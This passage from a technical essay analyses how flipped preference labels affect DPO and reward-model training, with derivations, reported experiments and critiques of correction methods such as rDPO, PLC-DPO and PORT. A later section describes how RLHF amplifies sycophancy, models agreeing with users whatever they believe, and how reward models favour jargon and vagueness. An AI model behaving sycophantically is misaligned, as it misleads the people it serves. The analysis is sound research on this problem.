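$$m = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

For a flip rate of 10% the balance is at 2.20, and for 40% it is at 0.41.

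Below this point, training still moves toward the better answers, and above it, the flipped pairs pull the margin back. So random flips cap the margin but don't make the model prefer the worse answer, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with a single pair of answers and thousands of noisy labels. Both a reward model and DPO ended up giving the better answer about an 80% chance of winning with 20% flips, and about 60% with 40% flips.

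The ceiling also limits the token scores. Suppose every careful annotator prefers "Canberra" in the earlier example, where the reference model writes "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%. With clean labels, the scores of the two words would keep moving apart as training continued. With 20% of the labels flipped and β = 1, they stop at 0.36 for "Canberra" and −1.03 for "Sydney", and the model writes "Canberra" 86% of the time. With 40% flipped, they stop at 0.14 and −0.26, and the model writes "Canberra" 69% of the time.

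The effect on what the model writes depends heavily on β, because a smaller β requires a larger change in probability to produce the same margin. At β = 0.1, the model with 20% flips would write "Sydney" less than one time in a million, and the model with 40% flips would write it about 1% of the time. If the labels are plentiful and the flips are random, a model can learn this fact almost perfectly even from a very noisy dataset.

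The margin between two long answers can reach the ceiling without any token's probability changing much. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.39 corresponds to a total change of 13.9 in log-probability. Spread evenly over two 200-token answers, that changes each token's probability by about 3.5%.

All of this assumes that the model treats the pairs as alike. Most datasets contain only one label for each pair, and a large model can memorize individual pairs. If the label is flipped, the factor stays above 0.5 until the worse answer has the higher score. The most affected tokens are then likely to be those that identify the pair, such as a name that appears nowhere else in the data. Short training limits this memorization, which may be one reason DPO tolerates noise as well as it does.

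### Errors average out across pairs, not within an answer

Dividing a noisy label equally among 200 tokens shrinks the signal and the error by the same factor, so it does not dilute the noise. Suppose the label has a 20% chance of being wrong, and count a correct push on a token as +1 and a wrong one as −1. Because all 200 tokens share the label, their average is +1 with 80% probability and −1 with 20% probability, the same as for a one-token answer. If each token instead had its own label with an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the average would be 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so it would practically never have the wrong sign.

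Errors can only average out across pairs that have something in common. The clearest case is a simple model that predicts labels from features of the text, such as a phrase or a bulleted list. For each pair, let $x_j$ be the number of times feature *j* occurs in one answer minus the number in the other. The label *s* is +1 if the first answer wins and −1 if it loses. A least-squares fit finds the weights

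$$\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top s$$

where each row of *X* contains the features of one pair. Random flips change the expected label from *s* to

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde s \mid x] = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid x] - \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid x] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid x]$$

The weights are linear in the labels, so randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies each weight by 1 − 2ε on average. At a flip rate of 20%, weights of 0.5 and −0.1 become 0.3 and −0.06. The weights keep their signs and order, and the model ranks any two answers as it did before.

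Statisticians knew of this pattern before language models. *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) proves that linear classifiers fitted by least squares tolerate uniform label flips at rates below 50%. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) finds the same factor for a classifier that averages the labelled examples, and shows that the factor doesn't change its decisions. In economics, *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* cites a 1998 result that misrecorded yes-or-no outcomes bias estimated effects in proportion to the sum of the two error rates, which is 2ε when the rates are equal. The result holds only if the errors are unrelated to the features. Errors that depend on an answer's content can change the weights in other ways, as a later section explains.

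Shrinking all of a reward model's scores by the same factor is fairly harmless. Multiplying every reward by 0.6 has the same effect in RLHF as raising the drift penalty β by two thirds. The trained model stays closer to where it started but moves in the same direction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning where answers are rewarded as right or wrong. The learning signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the two error rates. The model still improves on its starting point but settles at a lower accuracy than with clean rewards, however long training continues.

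Preference training normally uses the logistic loss instead of least squares, and under that loss strong preferences lose a larger share of their margin than weak ones. With plentiful labels and 20% of them flipped, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.57, and a true margin of 3 becomes 1.22. Suppose that naming the wrong capital lowers an answer's score by 3 points and untidy formatting lowers it by 1. If the model learns these penalties from separate pairs, noise reduces the ratio between them from 3 to about 2.1. So even random errors can make minor qualities count for relatively more in the token scores, although they don't reverse any preference.

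### Rare wording

More data makes the signs of the weights reliable, but it can't undo the shrinkage. When an effect is weak, a single label is nearly as random as a coin toss, so flips hardly add to the random variation and mainly shrink the signal by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Since random error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, keeping the same ratio of signal to error takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

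Two theoretical results have the same dependence on ε. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, bound the error of a corrected form of DPO by a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of parameters and *n* the number of pairs. To keep this bound constant at a 30% flip rate, *n* has to grow 6.25 times. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, found that for data whose two classes are hard to tell apart, the number of examples has to grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Both are statements about bounds in simplified models, so a developer shouldn't read 6.25 as the exact price of noise in a real project.

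Randomly flipped labels mainly distort the scores of rare wording. Suppose a phrase makes an answer slightly better, so that an answer with it beats one without it 60% of the time. Counting wins as +1 and losses as −1, the phrase has an average effect of 0.2. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the effect shrinks to 0.08, or a 54% win rate. The table gives the chance that the phrase loses more often than it wins in the data and so gets a weight with the wrong sign.

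| Pairs containing the phrase | Clean labels (effect 0.2) | 30% flips (effect 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 34% |
| 156 | 0.5% | 16% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Among a thousand such phrases with 25 pairs each, about 340 will get the wrong sign, compared with about 150 without flips. Each phrase would need 156 pairs, 6.25 times as many, to return to roughly the error rate of clean labels. A common phrase like "for example" may appear in 10,000 pairs and is very unlikely to get the wrong sign.

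A phrase that makes no difference to annotators will still typically appear to have an average effect of about 0.2, in one direction or the other, across 25 pairs. That is larger than the 0.08 that remains of the real effect, so token scores for rare wording are hard to trust even when their sign is right.

Neural networks share weights across phrases, so a model may use what it has learned about other capitals when it sees "Canberra", which effectively increases the number of relevant pairs. The same generalization can also spread a mistake about one rare fact to related facts. We can't tell from the least-squares model which effect is larger.

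### Experiments with added flips

If random label errors average out, performance should hold up well at first and then fall sharply as more labels are flipped. Suppose a model ranks answers by a single weight, which is four times as large as its random error when the labels are clean. The weight has the right sign 99% of the time when 20% of the labels are flipped, 95% at 30%, 79% at 40%, 66% at 45%, and 50% when the labels are completely random.

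Researchers have tested the effect of wrong labels by deliberately reversing labels and then training as usual. They measured the quality of whole answers or the accuracy of rankings, so the results provide little evidence about the scores of particular tokens.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern on two tasks. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training with 45% noise still improved the model somewhat, but training with completely random labels made it slightly worse than before training. That makes sense, because random labels still change the model, but not in a useful direction.

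The flip rate at which accuracy starts to fall depends on how easily the model can tell good examples from bad. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about how an AI might behave, flipping from 0 to 50% of the labels. One set was about acausal trades, which are bargains between parties that can't communicate, and the other was about a desire to remove safety precautions. In the model's internal representations, the positive and negative examples were 18.3 units apart for acausal trades but only 5.1 for safety precautions. Accuracy stayed high up to a larger flip rate for acausal trades, while for safety precautions it soon began to fall almost linearly. A smaller model separated the examples less well and tolerated less noise. The results fit their theory, but the theory treats each response as a single token, so it doesn't cover how a label is divided among the tokens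 of a long answer.

Wang and colleagues tested longer answers, using the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset and a collection of Reddit summaries. GPT-5 compared the resulting answers with those from the same model before preference training. For the reward models, the researchers sampled 20 answers from the original model and picked the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the new answer won with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels reversed.

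| Model and task | DPO, 0% | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | Reward model, 0% | Reward model, 20% | Reward model, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

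In every row, raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% hurt performance more than raising it from 0 to 20%. DPO lost 5.0 to 8.5 points over the first increase and 8.5 to 10.9 over the second. The decline is more even than the one-weight example suggests, perhaps because an answer depends on many features and the rare ones fail at lower flip rates.

Part of the explanation may also be that the original labels were noisy. Flips compound according to

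$$1-2\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = (1-2\varepsilon_{\text{original}})(1-2\varepsilon_{\text{added}})$$

Im and Li cite estimates of 25% to 30% noise in the HH data. If 25% of the labels were already wrong at random, reversing a random 20% of all labels would bring the total wrong to 35%, and reversing 40% would bring it to 45%. The experiments would then start well into the range where performance is falling.

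Yet *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a flatter curve on the HH data for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. DPO's scores ranked the two answers correctly 63.3% of the time without added flips, 62.3% with 10%, 62.9% with 20%, 58.5% with 30% and 57.0% with 40%. Accuracy hardly changed up to 20%, although it was low to begin with. Flips that depended on the answers' length were much more harmful, lowering accuracy to 51.7% at a flip rate of 10%.

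Corrupting a label can leave the preference pointing the same way. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on HelpSteer2 with grades from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), using a loss that takes the strength of each preference into account. They corrupted labels by replacing each with one of the seven grades at random. Only three of the seven favour the opposite answer, so corrupting 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of the preferences. The third column of the table gives the flip rate that would shrink the average label by the same amount. The last two columns give the percentage of pairs that the model ranked correctly on two reward-model benchmarks.

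| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 12.5% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 21% | 25% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 37.5% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 43% | 50% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

With 25% corruption, Afsharrad and colleagues' model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but lost 3.9 points on RewardBench, so their claim that performance matches the baseline holds only for RM-Bench. With 50% corruption the model still ranked most pairs correctly, and with 100% its rankings were close to guesses. These results are less surprising given that "50% corruption" leaves about as much signal as a 25% flip rate.

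Small differences in the table may be due to chance. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, accuracy fell to 61.9% with half the labels replaced but was 72.4% with three quarters replaced. It was 66.8% with entirely random labels, which can't have taught the model anything about reasoning.

In the same study, randomly moving every grade one level up or down had almost no effect, with a RewardBench average of 84.6%. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. This supports the idea that the harm comes from reversed preferences rather than imprecise labels.

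Experiments with randomly flipped labels probably show the harm from label noise at its mildest. Random flips are unrelated to what an answer contains, so their errors average out, whereas real mistakes are more likely to cluster on hard questions or particular kinds of wording. Earlier work in reinforcement learning reported large gains on mathematics problems even with 40% of the rewards randomly reversed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) challenges the conclusion that such training is robust to noise. In its experiments on a dataset with real errors, two techniques for stabilizing training did no better than the standard method.

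## Can weighting tokens differently undo noisy labels?

Weighting tokens differently can reduce the effect of flipped labels, but it can't undo them. A flipped label reverses the direction of the training signal on every token after the two answers diverge, and a positive weight changes only the signal's strength. Correcting the direction requires evidence that the label for the whole pair is wrong.

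### Correcting for an average flip rate

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell described in a 2023 note, uses label smoothing. It trains as if each recorded label had a probability ε of being the wrong way round, so the loss is 1 − ε times the DPO loss for the recorded order plus ε times the loss for the reverse order. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this loss is biased, because its average over random flips differs from the loss on clean labels. Their own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

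$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

The two methods change DPO in opposite directions. Write *u* for the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the recorded loser. Leaving out β, the factor on every token of the pair is

$$\text{DPO: } \sigma(-u) \qquad \text{cDPO: } \sigma(-u) - \varepsilon \qquad \text{rDPO: } \sigma(-u) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

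The table shows the push toward the better answer at a flip rate of 20%, when the model already favours that answer by a margin of 2. The last column gives the margin where training on many similar pairs settles.

| Method | Correct label | Flipped label | Average | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | −0.88 | −0.08 | 1.39 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | −0.68 | −0.20 | 0.75 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | −1.21 | 0.12 | Keeps growing |

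On a flipped pair, rDPO pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than DPO does. It still works because correct pairs are four times as common and also get a stronger push. However, giving each label a larger effect increases random variation.

cDPO does worse than DPO by this calculation, but its cap is useful when a model memorizes individual pairs. The push on a pair stops once the recorded winner leads by 1.39. With rDPO the push never falls below 0.33, so a model that can memorize a flipped pair keeps moving toward the wrong answer. Both methods need a value for ε, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose by cross-validation. Neither changes how the verdict is divided among tokens.

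### Estimating which labels are wrong

Other methods try to work out which pairs have wrong labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models a separate flip probability for each pair, and *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) proves that ideal pair weights would recover the result of training on clean labels.

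Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer one answer, but random flips at a rate of 20% reduce its share of the recorded labels to 74%. The odds fall from 9 to about 2.8, so labels for that answer need about 3.2 times the weight of labels against it to restore the original odds. Calculating this weight requires knowing the 90% figure. Qu and colleagues instead use an indirect signal by checking whether the model's preference stays the same after a program translates the prompt into Chinese and back. A model that always favours the longer answer would also pass this test.

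Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go further and let training reverse a label. Their method, posterior label correction, compares each pair's margin with a running average and spread of recent margins:

$$z = \frac{u - \text{average}}{\text{spread}}$$

The method treats a high *z* as evidence that the label is correct, a low *z* as evidence that someone flipped it, and a *z* near zero as evidence that the pair is a tie. It turns this evidence into three weights and uses them to mix three losses: ordinary DPO, DPO with the answers reversed, and a loss that discourages a large margin in either direction.

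Because *z* measures a pair's margin relative to the average, a pair can look flipped even when the model agrees with its label. If the average margin is 2 and the spread is 1.5, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a *z* of −1. At the setting Cho and colleagues used for their main results, the flipped case gets about 38 times the weight of the correct one if the two start out equal.

The detection works moderately well for random flips. When Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels, the average weight on the flipped case was 0.47 for reversed pairs and 0.20 for the rest. A randomly chosen reversed pair would have a higher weight than a randomly chosen untouched pair 73% of the time.

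The method did much worse when only hard pairs were reversed. With 5% of labels reversed, the reversed pairs got an average flip weight of 0.07 and the untouched pairs 0.28, so the method rated the untouched pairs as more likely to be mislabeled. This may be because the model already tends to rank hard pairs wrongly, so the reversed labels agree with its mistakes. With 30% reversed, detection was only slightly better than chance.

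Training still benefited from the correction when flips were random. On two datasets of AI-ranked or mixed preferences, the corrected model was about even with ordinary DPO without added flips, winning 50.0% and 50.9% of comparisons. With 30% of labels flipped, it won 72.3% and 69.5% against DPO trained on the same data. In a separate test on a smaller model, removing the reversal step lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 51.6%. Removing the cautious start, in which training begins with ordinary DPO and then corrects only confident cases, lowered it to 48.9%.

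### How PORT weights tokens

PORT, the method by Zhu and colleagues from which the Canberra example comes, gives each token position its own weight. They begin with the gradient bias, the difference between the average training step on noisy labels and on clean ones. In DPO, the factors for a correct and a flipped label always add up to 1, as 0.12 and 0.88 do in the table above. The bias is therefore

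$$B = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\eta(z) \sum_t \nabla\delta_t(z)\Big]$$

Here *z* is a pair of answers, not a relative margin as before, and η(*z*) is the probability that the pair's label is flipped. The term δ_t is the log-ratio of the token at position *t* in the chosen answer minus that of the token at the same position in the rejected one. Its gradient, ∇δ_t, is the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases δ_t fastest.

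Smaller weights reduce this bias but also distort what the model learns from correct pairs. Zhu and colleagues can't minimize the total directly, so they minimize an upper bound on it:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[w\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla\delta_t\rVert\big] + \frac{1}{\lambda} D_{\text{KL}}(p_w \,\Vert\, p)$$

The first term measures the noise that remains. The second measures how far the weights shift the data away from its original distribution, and λ sets the balance between the two. The best weights for this bound are

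$$w^* \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla\delta_t\rVert\big)$$

With λ = 1 and a flip probability of 0.3, a position with a gradient of size 1 gets a relative weight of 0.74, and one with a gradient of size 5 gets 0.22. If the flip probability is zero, all weights are equal.

Developers don't know the flip probability, and calculating a gradient for every position is expensive. PORT therefore uses ranks. It pools the probabilities of all tokens in a training batch and finds the share of tokens that each one exceeds. If *F* is that share, the weight at position *t* is

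$$w_t = 1.5\,\exp\big(-0.3\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})\big)$$

A position gets less weight if the model finds the rejected token more likely than the chosen one. (An overview diagram in the paper omits the minus sign, but the explanation requires it.)

Over 8,752 tokens, the rank difference had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, the flip probability times the gradient size. That accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, though Zhu and colleagues call the correlation strong. The rank difference also changes sign when the two answers are swapped, but the theory requires a weight that stays the same, as the gradient size does.

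The weights also vary much less than one would expect from a method meant to suppress corrupted tokens. Ranks lie between 0 and 1, so the weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02, and every position gets more weight than in ordinary DPO. If every weight were 1.5, PORT would equal DPO with β raised from 0.1 to 0.15.

Some of PORT's gains could therefore come from the larger β. While tuning settings, Zhu and colleagues measured the average margin on validation pairs with known correct labels. Raising the constant in front from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the margin from 0.09 to 0.31. Raising the constant in the exponent from 0.1 to 0.3, which makes the weights less equal, increased it only from 0.29 to 0.31.

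### Surprise is not the same as error

The theory assigns a flip probability to each pair of responses, so it can't show which token an annotator got wrong. Under this kind of noise, no such token exists, because the annotator chose the wrong response as a whole. Within a pair, the ideal weights depend only on how strongly each position would change the model. A large effect is a reason to be careful with a position, but not evidence that the position caused the error.

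Matching tokens by position makes the weights harder to interpret. In the original wording of the Australian example, "Canberra" sensibly shares a position with "Sydney". But if each word counts as one token, "compromise" shares a position with "city", so these two unrelated words get the same weight.

PORT also can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that contradicts the model. Suppose a model wrongly favors "Sydney" over "Canberra" as Australia's capital, with ranks of 0.8 and 0.1. A correct label gives their position a weight of 1.22. If a second model has the two ranks reversed, a flipped label also gets 1.22. The correct label is the most useful one for training the first model, yet a label that confirmed that model's mistake would get a weight of 1.85.

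A small experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows the same trade-off. They split 128 pairs by how clearly the model favoured the chosen answer before training. An independent reward model agreed with 82.8% of the labels in the clear half and 59.4% in the unclear half. Zhu and colleagues present PORT's slower learning on the unclear half as a success, but if the reward model is right, most of the labels in that half were correct too.

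Zhu and colleagues proved that slightly unequal weights reduce the bias under certain conditions, but when flips are uniform, this guarantee also fails at the start of training. It requires the flip rate to exceed the average of σ(−*m*), where *m* is the margin in favour of the better answer. That average is one half before training, so no flip rate below 50% meets the condition. At a flip rate of 20%, the margin has to reach about 1.39, the break-even point from the previous section. Before then, reducing a pair's weight removes more signal than noise. The condition is easier to meet if flips are concentrated on close pairs and the annotators are less certain than the model, but the proof still covers only the ideal weights, not the ranks.

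### PORT's results with artificial flips

Zhu and colleagues tested PORT on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with simulated feedback, and on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH data, reversing a share of the labels in both at random. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with those from the same model before preference training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

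| Method | AlpacaFarm, LLaMA2-7B, 30% flips | AlpacaFarm, Qwen3-4B, 30% flips | HH, 20% flips | HH, 30% flips | HH, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8 | 46.3 | 59.3 | 56.8 | 53.4 |
| cDPO | 60.5 | 46.9 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 57.6 |
| rDPO | 62.1 | 50.4 | 64.2 | 62.6 | 58.4 |
| β-DPO | 63.2 | 50.2 | 66.7 | 64.3 | 60.9 |
| Dr.DPO | 61.6 | 52.5 | 65.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 |
| SamS | 64.8 | 53.8 | 65.9 | 65.8 | 60.1 |
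| PORT | 67.6 | 53.6 | 68.5 | 67.6 | 65.9 |

β-DPO adjusts β during training, Dr.DPO gives each pair a weight, and SamS chooses which pairs to train on as it goes. SamS came out slightly ahead of PORT on Qwen3-4B, though the 0.2-point difference is well within the variation between runs. PORT led everywhere else, and its lead on HH grew from 1.8 points at 20% flips to 4.1 at 40%. It also led when Zhu and colleagues made flips likelier for answers close in quality, a noise model they take from Im and Li. At a noise level of 40%, PORT won 62.5%, Dr.DPO 58.5% and DPO 53.5%.

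This is fairly good evidence that PORT beats plain DPO on noisy labels, but weak evidence that it beats the best alternatives. The HH results come from 100 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also report the share of answers that a classifier judged safe. With 40% of labels flipped, it was 53% for PORT and 48% for Dr.DPO, a difference of only five answers. Safe answers also aren't necessarily good ones. In one of their examples, a user asks about pushing a sister into a river, and the classifier judged the PORT model's reply harmless even though it was an unrelated story about Mother's Day.

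The results also don't show that weighting tokens differently is what helps. Showing that would require comparing PORT with a version that gives every position in a pair the pair's average weight, and with DPO at a larger β. Zhu and colleagues report neither comparison.

### Methods that score tokens directly

*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on certain tokens of the rejected answer. It scores tokens by how much more probability the current model assigns them than the reference model does, and penalizes those that score far enough above the median for that answer. The penalty grows as training proceeds.

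The TLRS-DPO paper reports how much the win rate fell on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of user instructions, after 20% of the labels were reversed. It compares TLRS-DPO with T-REG, which gets token scores by prompting the model, and with TIS-DPO, which uses token-level importance sampling. It doesn't specify whether the losses are percentage points or relative changes, but TLRS-DPO does best either way.

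| Method | Win rate, original labels | Loss with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62.8% | 8.7% |
| TIS-DPO | 70.2% | 5.4% |
| T-REG | 71.0% | 4.1% |
| TLRS-DPO | 73.4% | 2.9% |

Ji and Wan attribute the small loss to penalizing only high-risk tokens. That explanation is doubtful because the ordinary DPO loss still acts on every token, and the penalty adds to the error when a pair's labels are flipped. The "rejected" answer in such a pair is the better one, so if the model has learned to favour "Canberra", the penalty is likely to lower that word's probability further. A more plausible reason is that the penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point, which would limit what it learns from any label, right or wrong.

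T-REG's smaller loss is easier to explain, since a flip leaves its token scores unchanged. TIS-DPO also uses outside information. According to Zhu and colleagues, it estimates its token weights with external reward models, which adds computation and carries over those models' mistakes. The reward models could help identify wrong labels if they were trained on independent data, but they would repeat some of the errors if they were trained on the same noisy labels.

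Neither set of experiments shows whether weighting tokens is better than correcting pairs when both use the same information. Zhu and colleagues compared PORT only with methods that treat a pair as one unit. Ji and Wan compared TLRS-DPO with other token-level methods and plain DPO, but not with cDPO or rDPO.

### Flips and real disagreement

Reversing labels at random imitates misclicks rather than differences in taste. Cho and colleagues made one check against real disagreement, using the 10,461 pairs in MultiPref, each judged by several people. Using a model trained on other data, they calculated how much weight posterior label correction would give to the tie case. The average was 8.1% when annotators were unanimous, 9.0% when they were divided, and 10.0% when most called it a tie. The averages rise in the expected order, and with so many pairs the differences are unlikely to be chance,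 but they are too small to change training much. Even when most annotators called the pair a tie, about 90% of the weight went to the cases where one response is better.

They didn't train on MultiPref, so this doesn't show how the correction affects a model when people really disagree. They did train on the original HH labels, which include any annotator mistakes and disagreements. The corrected model won 56.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO. This useful gain could come from fixing mistakes, overruling annotators with unusual preferences, or both.

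Suppose 20% of annotators prefer a different answer from the rest because they apply a different standard, and a developer using rDPO mistakes this for carelessness and sets ε to 0.2. The correction then turns an 80–20 split into 100–0, and a 70–30 split into about 83–17. If the 20% belong to a particular group, the model learns as if that group had agreed with everyone else.

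## When does a bias that annotators share grow on its way to the tokens?

Random mistakes can leave a model with a systematic bias if annotators make more of them about some qualities than about others. Suppose careful annotators care equally about accuracy and clear layout, and no pair of answers differs in both. Accuracy is hard to check, so annotators pick the worse answer 40% of the time when two answers differ only in accuracy, compared with 10% when they differ only in layout. If annotators pick the worse answer at rate ε for a given quality, a least-squares model multiplies that quality's weight by 1 − 2ε.

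| Quality | True weight | Flip rate | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Layout | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Layout ends up with four times as much credit as accuracy, although nobody thinks it matters more. If the flip rate had been 25% for both, both weights would have been 0.5 and the two would have received equal credit. The logistic loss gives a similar result, turning true margins of 1 into about 0.19 for accuracy and 0.78 for layout.

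More labels of the same kind make the two weights more precise but leave their ratio at four. This causes errors when the two qualities conflict. Careful annotators would split evenly between an accurate answer with a messy layout and a tidy answer with a wrong fact, but the model scores the tidy one 0.6 higher. Even if accuracy mattered three times as much as layout, the model would still score the tidy answer higher. Among the tokens, line breaks and bullet points get too much of the reward, and words like "Canberra" get too little.

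### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A bias can also grow when annotators make no mistakes, because optimization can turn a modest majority preference into something the model does almost every time. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train several popular reward models. When only one of two answers used list-style formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

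Some of those answers were probably better for other reasons, but suppose the list was the whole reason. The Bradley-Terry model then gives lists a margin of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. At its optimum, RLHF multiplies the odds of writing a list by

$$e^{0.64/\beta}$$

where β is the drift penalty. With β = 1, a model that used lists half the time would now use them 65.5% of the time, which matches the annotators. With β = 0.1, it would use them 99.8% of the time. Annotators chose prose in about a third of these comparisons, and the model would almost never write it.

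*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same kind of growth in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they believe. The analysis assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimization, and the bias can still grow, so a shortage of data isn't the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarize its condition for growth as a covariance between agreement and reward in the answers of the starting model. For a small amount of optimization, the change in the share of agreeing answers is roughly

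$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{disagree}}\big)$$

where *p* is their share before training and the bars denote average rewards. Sycophancy therefore grows if agreeing answers earn more on average, even if the single best answer disagrees with the user.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared people with reward models directly. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on Skywork scored the same pairs. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices), while the reward models tended to score them higher (+0.36).

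They found that the reward models preferred the version with more structure in 89.5% of pairs, well above the 65.5% in the training data, but this increase alone doesn't show a learned error. A model that had learned the 65.5% rate perfectly would score the list 0.64 higher every time, so it would prefer the list in 100% of pairs where nothing else differed. People mostly liked the lists too, and disagreed with the models in only about 15% of the structure pairs. The results for jargon and vagueness are better evidence of a learned error, because there the models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time.

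These measurements are all of whole answers. How the extra credit is distributed within an answer depends on the training method, and DPO has a particular weakness in distributing it.

### Why DPO relies on exact wording

DPO tends to tie a preference to particular words, while a separate reward model can more easily tie it to their meaning. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language model, labels and loss. An explicit reward model computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit one sums DPO's token scores.

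They asked how training on one pair changes the score of some other answer. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that training changes only the network's last layer. For an explicit reward model, the change is then proportional to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

where each *h* is the representation of an answer, a long list of numbers, and the brackets measure how well two such lists line up. The new answer's score rises if its representation is closer to that of the chosen answer than to that of the rejected one. Representations mostly capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer usually gains as well.

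The exact words matter for an implicit reward model because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 50%, "the" 30% and "Sydney" 20%, and a label prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney". A small training step changes the three log-probabilities in the proportions +0.7, −0.3 and −1.3. The word "the" becomes less likely, even though it could begin the correct answer "the city of Canberra".

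Any other word absent from the pair would fall by the same 0.3, so the label can't help distinguish those words. Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for one-token answers. An implicit reward model's accuracy on words that weren't in its training data stays at 50%, however long it trains. An explicit reward model can rank such words correctly if its representations are good enough.

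They tested the idea with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with some statement. In the training data, four ways of agreeing were always preferred to four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model learned these preferences perfectly. On paraphrases of the same eight replies, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had moved the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction.

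They then trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on larger datasets. In the chat experiment, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. The table shows how often each kind of reward model ranked two answers correctly.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New answers from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
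| Chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New answers from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
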